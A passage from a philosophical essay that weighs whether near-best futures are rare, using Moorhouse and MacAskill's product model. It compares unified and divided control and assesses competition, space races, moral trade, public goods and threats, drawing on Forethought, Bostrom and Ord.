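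This argument depends on the civilisation being enormous. A civilisation that fills only ten star systems and devotes a thousandth as much to bad things as to good ones scores 0.91 − 0.01 = 0.90. One that fills ten million star systems with the same proportion of bad things scores about 0.0001. On a view of this kind, humanity could get close to the best future by staying small and reasonably decent. Whether near-best futures are rare therefore depends on whether civilisation would spread through space by default. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it probably would, but limiting expansion requires much less precise steering than removing every bad thing.

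The joint method gives an easygoing view, because a civilisation can contain many bad things and still come close to the maximum. Moorhouse and MacAskill find such views implausible for several reasons. The first is *scale-tipping*. A future with a million galaxies of bad things, and just enough galaxies of good things to cancel them out, is no better than extinction. On an easygoing view of this kind, adding a single common-sense utopia around one star would make that future mostly-great. A change that small shouldn't make so much difference.

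Another objection to any view that limits only humanity's contribution is that it violates *stochastic dominance*, the principle that one prospect is better than another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. Suppose the rest of the universe is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. The first option adds 10 either way, for a total of 10 or 110. The second option adds 111 if the rest is worth 0 and subtracts 89 if it is worth 100, for a total of 111 or 11. The second option is better by this principle. But if the limit applies to humanity's contribution, and harms count in the same way as benefits, the first option scores 0.91 and the second scores about 0.001.

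The last problem concerns very bad futures. If there is a low limit on how good a future can be but no limit on how bad it can be, even a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a near-best one, and extinction may look preferable to taking the risk. If there is also a limit on how bad a future can be, other strange choices follow. In a world already close to that limit, a 50–50 gamble could be an improvement however much suffering losing would add, provided that winning would add enough good to cancel the existing suffering.

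### The strongest case for being easygoing

A defender of easygoing liberalism can begin by denying that freedom is just one more factor in the product. *Optimization and its Discontents*, a Cosmos Institute essay against MacAskill's later work on population ethics, offers support for this defence by drawing on John Stuart Mill and Karl Popper. Mill held that nobody can tell in advance which way of life will suit a person, so a society has to learn from "experiments in living". Popper added that we can't know today what we will only discover tomorrow. People work out what is worth wanting by living, arguing and changing their minds, and a theorist who ranks whole futures has to assume what they will conclude.

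On this account, a free society is good at finding and correcting mistakes, including those about wellbeing or digital minds. A society that keeps learning might even do better than any fixed plan. But people can be free without looking for such mistakes, and a contented majority may not want to find them. Moorhouse and MacAskill also suggest that future people could engineer their own preferences, and those of their children, until they were fully satisfied with mediocre circumstances.

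If no theorist can rank futures, as the argument from ignorance holds, then nobody can say that a free and abundant world is worth at least half as much as the best feasible one. Cosmos Institute accepts that some futures are much better than others, but its argument gives us more reason to distrust any scale for ranking them than to place the common-sense utopia near the top.

Another defence appeals to values that people can fully satisfy. Parents who want their children to flourish don't want 10^22 more children. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse describes someone who wants only that their own "neck of the woods" goes well and that the rest of the future avoids anything morally repugnant. He thinks such positions may be less tenable than they first appear but are "not totally doomed".

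This defence is strongest for people who reject moral realism, the view that there are objective facts about value. MacAskill says that they can replace "the correct moral view" with the preferences they would have after ideal reflection. Those preferences need not be impartial or grow with the size of the universe. The dominance objection also doesn't apply to a person who cares about one region for its own sake, because it assumes that the total value of the universe is what matters. But that person must accept that a flourishing galaxy far away is no better than an empty one.

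The second half of their wish, that nothing repugnant exists anywhere, may also be hard to satisfy if civilisation fills 10^22 star systems. The same exacting demand made the separate method fussy. This person may therefore be very fussy about bad things, even though they are easygoing about good ones.

Easygoing views also have considerable intuitive support. If fewer than 1% of futures are mostly-great, many wonderful futures must be worse than a 60–40 gamble between a near-best future and extinction, but few people would prefer the gamble. Moorhouse and MacAskill answer that people tend to overrate improvements just within reach, then raise their expectations once they have them. But the same habit could make people underrate a world they are used to, so it isn't clear which judgement to correct.

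### Whether the objections are decisive

MacAskill has since given reasons to doubt that fussy views are any easier to accept. The clearest example of a fussy view is total utilitarianism, the leading linear view. His draft *The Saturation View* (Forethought, 2026), which grew out of work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, lists consequences of total utilitarianism that MacAskill finds very unintuitive. For example, it implies that a billion galaxies of bliss would be worse than a billion billion galaxies of extreme suffering plus a sufficiently large number of lives barely worth living.

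The draft proposes a bounded view that doesn't single out humanity's contribution. Each good experience adds value, but further experiences of nearly the same kind add less and less, so the value from each kind has a limit. Bad experiences subtract value in the same way, and the value of a world is the total from good experiences minus the total from bad ones. If alien experiences are unlike ours, they don't change how much value ours contribute. Humanity's contribution could then approach a limit of its own, and because the view still evaluates the whole world, it avoids the dominance problem.

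This view is still fussy, but about variety. Getting close to the maximum would probably take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience, so a universe of identical blissful minds would score very low. But a small amount of suffering in a huge and varied civilisation would lower the score only slightly, because no single kind of life or experience contributes much to the total. A view can therefore count goods and bads separately without implying that a near-best future must contain almost nothing bad.

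Its worst problem is what Forethought calls "cheap suffering". Once a world contains enough suffering of one kind, more of it subtracts almost no value, so adding a vast amount of it along with one barely good life can count as an improvement. MacAskill argues that every view with a lower limit on value faces an equally bad problem if it ranks uncertain prospects by expected value. The only ways to avoid this are to accept fanaticism or to stop ranking prospects by expected value.

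That weakens the case against easygoing views. The strange choices that come with a lower limit can't count specifically against them, because fussy views with a lower limit lead to similar choices, and removing the limit brings back fanaticism. Scale-tipping and the violation of dominance do count against easygoing views of the joint kind, since the draft's bounded view avoids both. But these joint views match the common judgement that a peaceful, happy and free world would be most of what we could hope for.

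Premise 1 is therefore more likely than not, in my judgement's plainest terms, but nobody has shown that it must be true.

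## What is lost when control is divided

If near-best futures are rare, what people lose by sharing power depends on how they share it. Two groups could each take charge of different issues for the whole world, or each could take charge of every issue in half of it. Moorhouse and MacAskill's product model lets us compare these two arrangements.

### Dividing by issue and by region

The example that follows is the author's own illustration. Suppose humanity faces five large decisions, such as how to treat digital minds and how many people to create. Each decision gets a score from 0 to 1, and the value of the future is the product of the five scores. Every decision-maker has a quality U, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and scores U on each decision it makes. There are three ways to assign the decisions:

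- *One controller makes all five.* The future is worth U^5, which averages 1/6, or about 0.167.
- *Five independent groups make one decision each, for the whole world.* This is the original product model, so the value averages 1/32, or about 0.031.
- *A hundred independent groups run one region each and make all five decisions there.* The value of the world is the average of the regional values. Each region averages 1/6, so the world does too.

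The standard deviation of U^5, which measures how widely its values spread, is √(1/11 − 1/36) ≈ 0.25. Averaging a hundred independent regions divides that by √100 = 10, giving about 0.025. The table uses 0.48 as the value of the best feasible future, as in Moorhouse and MacAskill's model, so a mostly-great future needs a value of 0.24.

| Who decides | Average value | Chance of at least 0.24 | Chance of less than 0.01 |
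|---|---|---|---|
| One controller | 0.167 | 25% | 40% |
| Five groups, one issue each | 0.031 | 1.5% | 51% |
| A hundred groups, one region each | 0.167 | about 0.3% | almost none |

Dividing control by issue destroys more than four-fifths of the expected value. The reason is easier to see with only two decisions, where the expected value is 1/3 under one controller and 1/4 under two groups. A bad controller makes both mistakes in the same future, which one mistake would have spoiled anyway, and a good controller gets both decisions right. When two groups decide separately, one group's mistake often spoils a future in which the other decided well.

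Dividing by region doesn't change the expected value, but it removes both the best and the worst results. A single controller beats the regional average of 1/6 only about 30% of the time, but the rare excellent controllers make up for the poor ones. Step 5 is therefore correct that both kinds of division give up most of the upside. However, only division by issue lowers expected value. A risk-averse evaluator might prefer division by region to a single controller.

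The 0.24 threshold favors divided control. If a single controller has a real chance of taking charge, the best feasible future in this example has a value close to 1, so a future needs a value of about 0.5 to count as mostly great. A single controller reaches that higher threshold 13% of the time, five groups reach it 0.08% of the time, and a hundred regions almost never do.

### How much the assumptions matter

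The most questionable assumption is that good judgement carries over from one issue to another. If being right about digital minds makes a controller no more likely to be right about population, a single controller also averages 1/32, as does each region. Even with divided control, five groups that always had the same quality would average 1/6. The loss comes from the groups' quality varying independently, and groups that read the same books and argue with one another may not be very independent.

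Dividing control by issue can also give each decision to people who understand it. If society could find the best of three candidates for every issue, each score would average 3/4 and the value of the future would average (3/4)^5 ≈ 0.24, which is higher than the average under a random single controller. Choosing the best of three candidates to control everything would raise the average to 3/8, but only if that candidate's judgement were equally good on all five issues. If value were the average of the scores instead of their product, all three arrangements would have the same expected value of 1/2.

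The hundred regions also need to be independent of one another. If their values have a correlation of 0.25, the standard deviation for the world rises from 0.025 to about 0.13. One shared ideology could then produce a very good or very bad result almost everywhere, much as a single controller could.

Averaging the regions' values makes sense on a linear view, where one excellent region out of a hundred adds only about a hundredth of what was possible. Regional division looks much better on a bounded view that a single excellent region could satisfy. The chance that at least one of the hundred regions is worth 0.9 or more is 88%, compared with 2% for a single controller.

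### Where regional division fails

Other bounded views count goods and bads separately, so a tiny amount of bad can keep a huge civilisation from being mostly-great. Suppose any decision-maker with a quality below 0.01 does something so terrible that the entire world is worth 0. A single controller has a 1% chance of doing this. The chance that all hundred regions avoid it is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the expected value of the divided world falls from 0.167 to about 0.06. With a thousand regions, at least one would almost certainly reduce the world's value to 0.

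The regions could respond by agreeing on a short list of things that nobody may do. Enforcing it would require an authority above the regions, but that authority could leave every other decision to them. Agreeing on the list would be harder, because environmentalists who want most of the universe left as a nature reserve would ban what many others regard as the main source of value.

A single controller isn't much safer on such views. The example counts only the worst 1% of decision-makers, but an otherwise excellent controller could fail to notice that something is bad, and would then allow it everywhere.

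Regions can't decide some things for themselves, such as whether a world war takes place, whether a self-copying weapon gets loose, or who may claim unsettled space. If an independent group makes one of the five decisions for everybody and the regions make the other four, the expected value is 1/2 × 1/5 = 0.1. If two separate groups make two of the decisions for everybody, it falls to 1/4 × 1/4 ≈ 0.06. Regional division therefore keeps its advantage only to the extent that regions can decide for themselves.

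### Majorities that ban what others value

People can also share power by voting together on every issue. Forethought warns that a majority could then ban goods that it doesn't especially value, even if a minority values them highly. Suppose that 60 of 100 voters mildly dislike a practice and would each lose 1 unit of wellbeing if it were legal, while the other 40 would each gain 10. The ban passes 60 to 40, which prevents a total loss of 60 units for the majority but also prevents a total gain of 400 for the minority.

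Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that even a broadly liberal future could ban the most valuable goods because they seem unnatural or likely to disturb public order, much as most countries today ban most recreational drugs. In the product model, the ban pushes one score toward 0 across the whole world, even if many voters had exactly the right values. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect a similar problem with digital beings, since the people who are right about how to treat them may lose to a hostile majority or a powerful minority.

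Votes may not reflect anyone's considered view of what is good. Forethought notes that people sometimes vote to show loyalty to a social group, and that a procedure for giving everyone what they want can reach very different results from one that pools people's best guesses about what is right. If most people want pleasant lives and have no interest in digital minds, then even a perfectly fair procedure for giving people what they want will neglect digital minds.

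A single controller who shares the majority's tastes would be no better, because they would impose the same ban and nobody could vote to repeal it. Pluralistic control also doesn't have to mean majority rule. Constitutional rights can protect some goods from a vote, a minority can bargain for an exemption, and regions can vote separately. If each of a hundred regions had a 60% chance of imposing the ban, we would still expect about 40 to allow the good.

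These protections work best when the majority doesn't mind what happens elsewhere, and badly when it objects to something existing anywhere, as most people today would object to slavery on a distant planet. The majority may also be right to object. A rule that lets every minority keep whatever it values most would protect a minority that values something terrible, and on views that are very sensitive to bad things, that could be worse than the ban.

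### Competition that selects for growth

Besides allowing some people to make harmful decisions, divided control could lead to a future that nobody decided on. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi defines an *evolutionary future* as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen.

Farming is the main historical example. It produces more food from a given piece of land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies could support more people and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Nobody chose this change for humanity, and it happened even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased.

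*Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) calls the general pattern a *multipolar trap*. Rivals compete for one thing, and some find they can get more of it by sacrificing something else they value. The others have to do the same or lose, so the sacrificed value can eventually disappear. Spare resources, physical limits and coordination restrain these traps, but Alexander argues that technological change will weaken all three.

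Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, describes two ways this could leave a rich and complex civilisation with almost nothing worthwhile in it. Both involve *uploads*, human minds copied from brains into computers. In one scenario, uploads hire specialised software to do their arithmetic, then their talking, and finally their decision-making. Uploads that insist on doing these things themselves are less efficient and lose out. Society may end up as a collection of very sophisticated modules with no conscious being among them. In the other scenario, the uploads remain conscious, but competition leaves them no time for friendship, art or play.

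Things have gone well so far under conditions that may not last, so past success is not a reason for comfort. Bostrom points out that human desires aren't adapted to modern conditions. For example, few men try to have as many children as possible by donating to sperm banks. Most people have become richer because economies have grown faster than populations, and populations grow slowly partly because children take years to mature. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly and double in number within days. Even a civilisation spreading in all directions at the speed of light couldn't find new resources that fast, so average income could fall to bare subsistence.

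A small difference in growth rates can eventually change who controls the world. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who care about living well start with 99% of all wealth and grow it by 2% a year, while people who care only about growth start with 1% and grow it by 3%. After 1,000 years, the first group holds about 0.6% of the total. Its members may be far richer than before, and if the law still protects their property, nobody has stolen from them. Bostrom would still call the result a disaster, because the second group holds resources that could have gone to something worthwhile.

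Bostrom considers two remedies. People could try to stop purely competitive agents from ever appearing, but some people already have such preferences, and preventing new ones might require a static society without experiments. The better remedy is to change which agents succeed, for example by taxing the outsourcing of mental functions and subsidising whole, conscious minds. A single country can't do this for long, because countries without the tax will outgrow it. Bostrom therefore concludes that only a singleton could control evolution.

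Individual choice may not be enough to preserve conscious and playful minds, even if nearly everybody would like them to survive. Each person's contribution makes almost no difference, so each leaves the task to others. Forethought makes the related point that society could fail in this way even if nearly everyone were motivated by the same moral view. Competition can therefore do great harm even when people agree about values.

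### Whether competition has to end badly

Bostrom's argument supports the need for coordination much better than the need for unified control, since a singleton needs one top-level authority but can still have many powerholders. People with different values need to agree on some limits to stop ruinous competition, but this requires much less agreement than building one particular near-best future. Bostrom doesn't claim that the bad scenarios are the default, and he warns that a singleton could increase the risk of a permanent, worldwide tyranny.

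Assadi names three conditions that could each prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many parties, and a strong advantage for defence over attack. Assuming that such a future is inevitable if all three are missing, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither of the others)

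Someone who gives each of the three conditions a 50% chance should give an evolutionary future at least a 12.5% chance. Two of the conditions leave power divided. Assadi argues that ruling out such a future requires very confident beliefs about where civilisation is heading.

Better technology might make coordination easier. States often fail to reach agreements because they can't verify each other's strength or trust each other's promises, but they might one day build machines together to enforce a treaty. Assadi also shows how such technology can fail. A 2015 programming contest asked entrants to write software for checking that a country was dismantling its nuclear weapons. The code had to look legitimate to expert judges while secretly allowing cheating, and the winning program would accept an object with very little nuclear material as a warhead.

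A strong defence would remove the need for agreement. The people of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean kept hunting and gathering because, before ships could reach them, no farmers could compete with them. Distance in space might protect future societies similarly, and in tens of billions of years the expansion of the universe will separate groups of galaxies completely. Another argument is that people with good values could compete as hard as anyone until they were safe, and then live by those values. Assadi credits the researcher Carl Shulman with an early version of this argument.

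Forethought observes that people who care about the distant future have reason to save more, so their share of wealth could rise. This challenges the growth example's assumption that people with good values always grow more slowly. But patient people may also be selfish or follow a misguided ideology, and humanity may make its most important decisions before they have had time to get ahead. A society that competes ruthlessly for centuries may also forget why it started competing, since, as Bostrom notes, a population's values may drift from one generation to the next.

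In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, Carlsmith treats built-in disadvantages of good values as the hardest version of the problem. His example is "locust-like" value systems, which care only about growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. One commenter on the talk guessed that doing nothing about them would lose about 20% of expected value, and favoured serious precautions if defence in space might prove weak. That is one person's estimate, but it shows that someone can take the problem seriously without expecting competition to destroy nearly all value.

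Competition has often produced cooperation too. Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, gives multicellular organisms and human societies as examples, and considers it unclear whether evolution or a unified government will determine the future. *The Choice Transition* describes deliberate steering as a way out of competition: people act on large-scale preferences and look far enough ahead to shape the forces that come next. As described, this steering doesn't all have to serve one set of values.

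I think competition is a serious reason to doubt that an unregulated divided world would go well, but a weak reason to prefer a dictator. How much value competition would destroy depends largely on whether defence beats attack in space, which nobody knows yet.

### Races to claim space

Even if people with good values could preserve those values in the regions they control, competition could determine who gets those regions. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that the first wave of settlement will capture essentially all the resources humanity will ever have, and that it could begin within years or decades if AI causes explosive industrial growth. If whoever arrives first owns what they find, most of space could go to the few who were most willing and able to grab it. A race among many powerholders could then end with control concentrated in the hands of whoever had the fastest ships, who would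 not necessarily have the best values.

Racing also wastes resources. In a standard economic model of a contest, n equal rivals compete for a prize worth 1, and each rival's chance of winning is its share of total spending. A rival that spends x, when total spending is X, expects to gain

x/X − x

When everyone responds as well as possible to everyone else, each of the n rivals spends (n − 1)/n² of the prize. Together they spend (n − 1)/n of it, which is half with two rivals and 90% with ten. If the rivals use up resources that could have supported good lives, the race lowers the expected value of the future, whereas peaceful division by region did not.

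In the same model, the rivals have good reason to avoid the race. Each of ten racers expects a net gain of only 1/100 of the prize, but would get 1/10 from an equal split. The split is ten times better for each of them even if they disagree about what to do with the resources. They only need to agree on an allocation before the first ships leave and have some way to enforce it.

Enforcing a shared law may be difficult when settlers are millions of years of travel apart. Bostrom suggests giving every coloniser a basic desire to obey that law and to pass the desire on to its descendants. He also suggests that a singleton could delay large-scale settlement until it knew how to do this reliably. Without a singleton, waiting is riskier, because one party that leaves early could take what the others were saving. A rival with much faster ships would also have less reason to accept an equal share.

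Equal shares could still lead to a poor result. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that if trade is limited, many resources may go to people who have no use for them, waste them or use them for harm. Strong defences in space would protect good societies from growth-obsessed neighbours, but they would also protect whoever won an unfair race, so it is more important to settle the allocation before anyone leaves.

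## What trade and compromise can recover

A bad allocation of space does less damage if the owners can trade afterwards. Moral trade is also the main reply to premise 3, the claim that only unified control can steer precisely enough to reach a near-best future.

Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, gives the example of two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants to reduce animal suffering. Paul gives 10% of his income to charities that help the world's poorest people, and he doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that he will stop eating meat and she will give 1% of her income to fight poverty. Paul gives up a small convenience, and the poor receive several hundred dollars a year. For that modest sum, Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering. Both think the deal makes the world better, although neither has changed the other's mind.

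Paul and Victoria each judge the deal against a *default*, meaning what would have happened without the deal. Paul gains only if Victoria wouldn't have given the money anyway, and Victoria gains only if Paul wasn't already going to give up meat.

Trades like this could undo some of the damage from dividing control by issue. Take the five groups that each make one decision for the whole world. Suppose that each group rates its own decisions at 1, and thinks every other group's quality is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. With one decision each, a group expects a future worth (1/2)^4 ≈ 0.06 by its own standards. If the groups split the world into five equal regions instead, and each makes all five decisions in its own region, a group expects

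1/5 × 1 + 4/5 × 1/6 ≈ 0.33

All five groups would accept the swap, provided the decisions can differ from region to region. But 0.33 is still short of mostly-great, because each group cares equally about all five regions. They could gain far more if they cared about different regions.

### One galaxy for some, the rest for others

Forethought imagines a future in which most people hold common-sense moral views and think a common-sense utopia achieves nearly everything worth having, while a smaller group are total utilitarians. The larger group could turn the Milky Way into its utopia and leave every other reachable galaxy to the utilitarians. The utilitarians would give up only one galaxy in about 20 billion, so the future would still be worth almost 1 by their standards. The larger group would lose almost nothing, because it has little use for the other galaxies.

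The utilitarians don't need much power to get this result. Suppose they start with 1% of every galaxy, which without trade would give them about 1% of the value possible by their standards. They can offer their 1% of the Milky Way in exchange for everyone else's 99% of the distant galaxies, and people who care only about their own galaxy should accept. Each group can then steer its own part of the universe precisely, and the future is near-best on both views even though no single group controls all of it.

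People could also trade because some want habitable planets while others want beautiful regions left alone, because some want resources sooner than others do, or because some are more willing to bet on a distant galaxy that aliens may already have settled. Forethought expects these differences to persist as technology advances. Trades based on conflicting predictions would probably become rarer, since everyone could consult superintelligent AI advisers.

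The Milky Way deal works only if the larger group cares little about what happens far away. Utilitarians could easily bargain with environmentalists who wanted to protect only the Earth, but they would compete for the same galaxies with environmentalists who wanted most of space left untouched.

### Goods that serve two views at once

People who want the same resources may still be able to share them. Two views are *resource-compatible* if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both, even if the best use of them on one view is nearly worthless on the other. For example, if some people care only about bliss and others mainly about wisdom, they could build a single society whose members are both very blissful and very wise. Forethought calls something like this a *hybrid good*.

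Hybrid goods do less for people with linear views. Suppose two groups with such views each hold half of all resources, and each considers the other's favourite use worthless. If each group spends its share on its own favourite use, it achieves 0.5 by its own standards, where 1 is the value of devoting all resources to that use. Let h be the value of a hybrid use, as a fraction of the best use on either view. If both groups devote everything to the hybrid, each achieves h, so they gain only if h is above 0.5 and can at most double what they had. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) reaches the same limit, and adds that a hundredfold gain would require one good that was nearly ideal by a hundred different value systems.

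The limit of two applies to groups of equal size. A small group could gain more, because a large group might convert a lot of its resources to the hybrid if doing so were almost free. Suppose the small group holds a share s of everything and contributes all of it, and that a total share T goes to the hybrid. The large group gives up T − s of its favourite use and gets hT in return, so it accepts as long as T is no more than s/(1 − h). The small group therefore ends up with at most

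s × h/(1 − h)

If a hybrid were 90% as good as the best use on both views (h = 0.9), a group with 1% of resources could get up to 0.09, nine times its starting value. To reach 0.5, it would need a hybrid about 98% as good.

Hybrids that good are probably rare between linear views. If value per unit of resources is fat-tailed, the best arrangement of matter on each view is likely to be very specific, and a compromise between two such arrangements may be poor by both standards. Forethought also notes that similar views can be harder to reconcile than different ones. For example, Annie and Bob both think worship is supremely important, but they worship different gods, and no act of worship serves both. Claudia cares mostly about the environment, so either of them can probably strike a better bargain with her than with each other.

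Without good hybrids, the value of the future on a linear view depends mainly on how many resources the view's supporters start with. Few people today care about distant galaxies, and those who do are unusually altruistic, so altruists might get a large share of those galaxies. Forethought roughly guesses that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with linear preferences as in the whole population. But if 1 person in 1,000 were this altruistic, altruists would still make up only about 1% of the people competing for distant galaxies, and some of them would have the wrong values.

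Linear preferences may also become more common. Once people are rich enough to have everything they want on a human scale, they may spend the rest of their wealth on whatever they never tire of. Their goals needn't be moral. Someone might want to collect galaxies, or to have more monuments than a rival.

### Goods that everyone values a little

People with linear preferences can gain much more if, besides their private projects, they all care slightly about the same thing. A *moral public good* is something, such as poverty relief, that many people want to exist for moral reasons, whether or not they benefit from it. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* traces the idea to the economist Milton Friedman, who observed in 1962 that people might willingly help pay for poverty relief if they knew everyone else would too.

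Forethought expresses the condition for such a deal with a simple formula. Person i has the utility

u_i = x_i + m × y

Here x_i is what the person spends on a private project, such as simulated copies of themselves, and y is what everyone together spends on the shared good. The multiplier m is the value of a unit of the shared good compared with a unit of one's own project. Suppose there are N people with a budget of 1 each:

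- If everyone spends on private projects, each gets a utility of 1.
- If one person alone switches to the shared good, that person's utility falls to m, which is less than 1.
- If everyone switches, y equals N, and each gets m × N.

They all do at least as well by switching together if m × N ≥ 1, so N must be at least 1/m.

With m = 0.01, a joint switch needs at least 100 people to break even. Fifty people would each get 0.5 from switching instead of 1, so they would keep their private projects. With 1,000 people, each gets 10, and the whole budget goes to something that each person values only a hundredth as much as their own project.

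A single controller with these preferences would spend nothing on the shared good, because N would be 1. So if the correct moral view also recommends the shared good, dividing power raises the value of the future. A possible exception is a controller who accepts evidential decision theory, under which people treat their own choices as evidence about the choices of others who think alike. If this controller also believed that the universe contains many similar minds, they might fund the shared good on the assumption that those minds would do the same.

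Getting people to contribute is difficult because each person does better by keeping their budget, even though everyone is better off if everyone contributes. With 1,000 people and m = 0.01, someone who contributes along with everyone else gets 10, but someone who keeps their budget while the other 999 contribute gets 1 + 9.99 = 10.99.

Forethought modeled a contract that takes effect only if at least 90% of these 1,000 people sign it. Each person has a reason to sign only if their signature might decide whether the contract takes effect, and in the model's equilibrium it does so only about 33% of the time. Requiring every signature would remove the temptation to hold out, but one stubborn or confused person could then block the deal. People might even alter their own minds to stop caring about the shared good, so that they wouldn't be asked to pay for it. Forethought therefore prefers taxation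 to voluntary contracts, so the gains from dividing power depend on a government strong enough to collect the money.

Cooperation may also produce the wrong shared good. A nationalist might value national glory at 0.01 and a flourishing universe at 0.0001, compared with a private project at 1. Cooperating with a billion fellow nationalists on national glory would then be worth 10 million times as much to them as pursuing the private project alone, while cooperating with all 10 billion people on a flourishing universe would be worth only 1 million times as much. By their own standards, the nationalists would do better to make a separate deal. Other coalitions might cooperate to create lifeless nature reserves or inflict cruel punishments.

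The result also depends on how people respond to prices. Many people today seem to give a fixed share of their income to good causes, however much good each dollar does. If future people behaved the same way, the chance to multiply their contributions wouldn't lead them to give any more.

### Threats

A trade improves the world by both parties' standards, but a threat can make it worse by one party's standards whether or not they give in. Suppose Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could commit to mistreating huge numbers of them unless Bob hands over resources for her to use on something he considers worthless. If he gives in, he loses the resources, and if he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. Either way, the world would probably be better by his standards without Alice.

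Even rare threats could cancel the gains from trade on views that give bad things much more weight than good ones. Let t be the share of resources that people use to carry out threats, and let w be the number of units of good that one unit of bad cancels. If everything else goes perfectly, the future is worth

(1 − t) − w × t

With t = 0.01, the future is worth 0.98 if w is 1, but only 0.49 if w is 50, and slightly less than extinction if w is 100. The expected loss is the same if there is only a 10% chance that any threats are carried out, but they would then use a tenth of all resources. Someone with an ordinary moral outlook could accept a high w, because terrible experiences may take fewer resources to create than equally intense good ones.

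Threats can do harm even if nobody carries them out. People with good values may be less willing to threaten others, so they could gradually lose resources to extortion. Forethought also suggests that people who pool their resources for a shared good may be easier to threaten, because they all dislike the same things. It doubts that this would leave most of them worse off overall by their own standards, but people who care mainly about preventing bad things would bear most of the risk.

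A reader of Forethought's summary of these arguments asked whether threats would still be a problem if moral realism were true, since more intelligent people should have better-calibrated moral beliefs. Better calibration might bring people closer to agreement, and people who all cared about animals would have no reason to threaten to hurt them. But Alice could still threaten Bob without being wrong about ethics, as long as she knew what he cared about and wasn't moved by it herself.

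Trades can also be hard to distinguish from threats. Ord notes that someone with no concern for animals might start eating meat in the hope that others would pay them to stop. He doesn't expect such incentives to make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop making offers in any area where the offers did more harm than good. This is less reassuring about threats, because the victim doesn't start the exchange. A victim could discourage threats by credibly refusing ever to give in, but would then have to accept the harm if someone carried out a threat anyway.

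Nobody has a good estimate of how common executed threats would be. Researchers have published little on the subject, partly because they worry that spreading knowledge of it could make threats more likely. Forethought says it hasn't studied the problem in depth, and it isn't sure that all parties would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would last.

### Verdicts on different moral views

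For each main kind of moral view, Forethought uses these arguments to judge whether trade would lead to a mostly-great future if that view were correct. The table shows its conclusions. The middle column assumes that people use a small but meaningful share of resources to carry out threats.

| Correct moral view | With executed threats | With threats prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded, goods and bads counted jointly, bads not weighted heavily | Likely | Likely |
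| Bounded, counted jointly, bads weighted heavily | Unlikely | Likely |
| Bounded, goods and bads counted separately | Unlikely; value probably zero or negative | Likely |
| Linear, bads not weighted heavily | Uncertain; plausible only if unusually resource-compatible with other common views | Unlikely |
| Linear, bads weighted heavily | Unlikely | Unlikely |

Preventing threats changes the conclusion for two of the five kinds of view, but not for the linear ones, because their supporters would still be competing with others for the same galaxies. On bounded views of humanity's contribution, a modest share of the universe may be enough, so Forethought recommends giving some resources to people whose values are easy to satisfy, which would take very little from everyone else.

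The verdict on views that count goods and bads separately seems too optimistic. On such a view, even a tiny share of bad things can spoil a huge civilisation, and many of those things would not involve threats. Trade could remove some of them, because people who cause harm out of habit or convenience might stop for a small payment. Someone who wanted the harmful thing for its own sake, and wanted as much of it as possible, would be much more expensive to buy out.

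The verdicts on linear views may be too pessimistic, since Forethought published them in 2025, before its article on moral public goods. If nearly everyone gives some weight to the correct linear view, a large enough group could agree to devote most of its resources to what that view recommends. But people would need to share a very specific idea of what is good. "Flourishing" may be too vague, because two people who both want it can still disagree about which minds and experiences to create, and on a fussy view that disagreement could lose most of the value.

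### When trade would fail

Trade can't promote a value that nobody holds. Forethought's case assumes that at least about one person in a million, weighted by power, would reach the correct moral view and want to spend most of their resources on it. If power is concentrated among a few people, there may be no such person among them.

Even with willing partners, trade requires trust. Ord distinguishes *factual trust*, confidence that the other side is keeping the bargain, from *counterfactual trust*, confidence that it wouldn't have done the same thing anyway. Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make contracts unbreakable and negotiation almost effortless, which would largely solve the problem of factual trust but not necessarily that of counterfactual trust. A contract can force Paul to avoid meat without establishing whether he would have avoided it anyway. People could exploit this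 by hiding what they already planned to do.

A majority could also ban the goods that a minority most wants to buy, or the first settlers could claim everything under rules that don't allow exchange. Institutions would have to prevent both.

The timing of a deal also matters. Forethought notes that if people bargained today, many might be satisfied with goods they would soon have enough of, such as comfort and security. Once extremely rich, they may want more of everything without limit and be much harder to satisfy. A 2026 post, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, argues for making some agreements before advanced AI transforms the economy, while nobody knows who will come out ahead, because such deals are more likely to reflect mutual benefit than bargaining power. The post also discusses ways to cancel clearly mistaken deals, since people bargaining this early would know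 very little about what they were giving away.

### How far these arguments moved MacAskill

Arguments about agreement and trade led MacAskill to raise his estimate of the future's value, given survival, from below 0.01 in his book *What We Owe the Future* to between 0.05 and 0.1. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, he calls partial agreement combined with trade the most likely route to a near-best future. He thinks this puts the expected value "comfortably above 1%", but only if we set aside *s-risks*, the risks of astronomical suffering.

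If no future is worse than extinction, an expected value of 0.1 limits the chance of a near-best future to 0.1/0.9, or about 11%, and the chance of a mostly-great one to 0.1/0.5, or 20%. An expected value of 0.05 would halve both limits. If some futures are worse than extinction, the limits are looser, because those futures would offset a higher chance of good ones. But executed threats could bring about such futures, so anyone who takes these threats seriously should probably put the expected value of the future lower than MacAskill does.

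## Whether a single controller would aim at the right target

If one controller could get the whole future right, nobody would need to trade. Premise 4 is that some controller who could actually come to power might do this. Value fragility is the main reason to think the future needs precise steering, but it also makes a suitable controller harder to find. If small errors in values ruin a future, the controller's own values must be almost free of error.

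### Fragility between people

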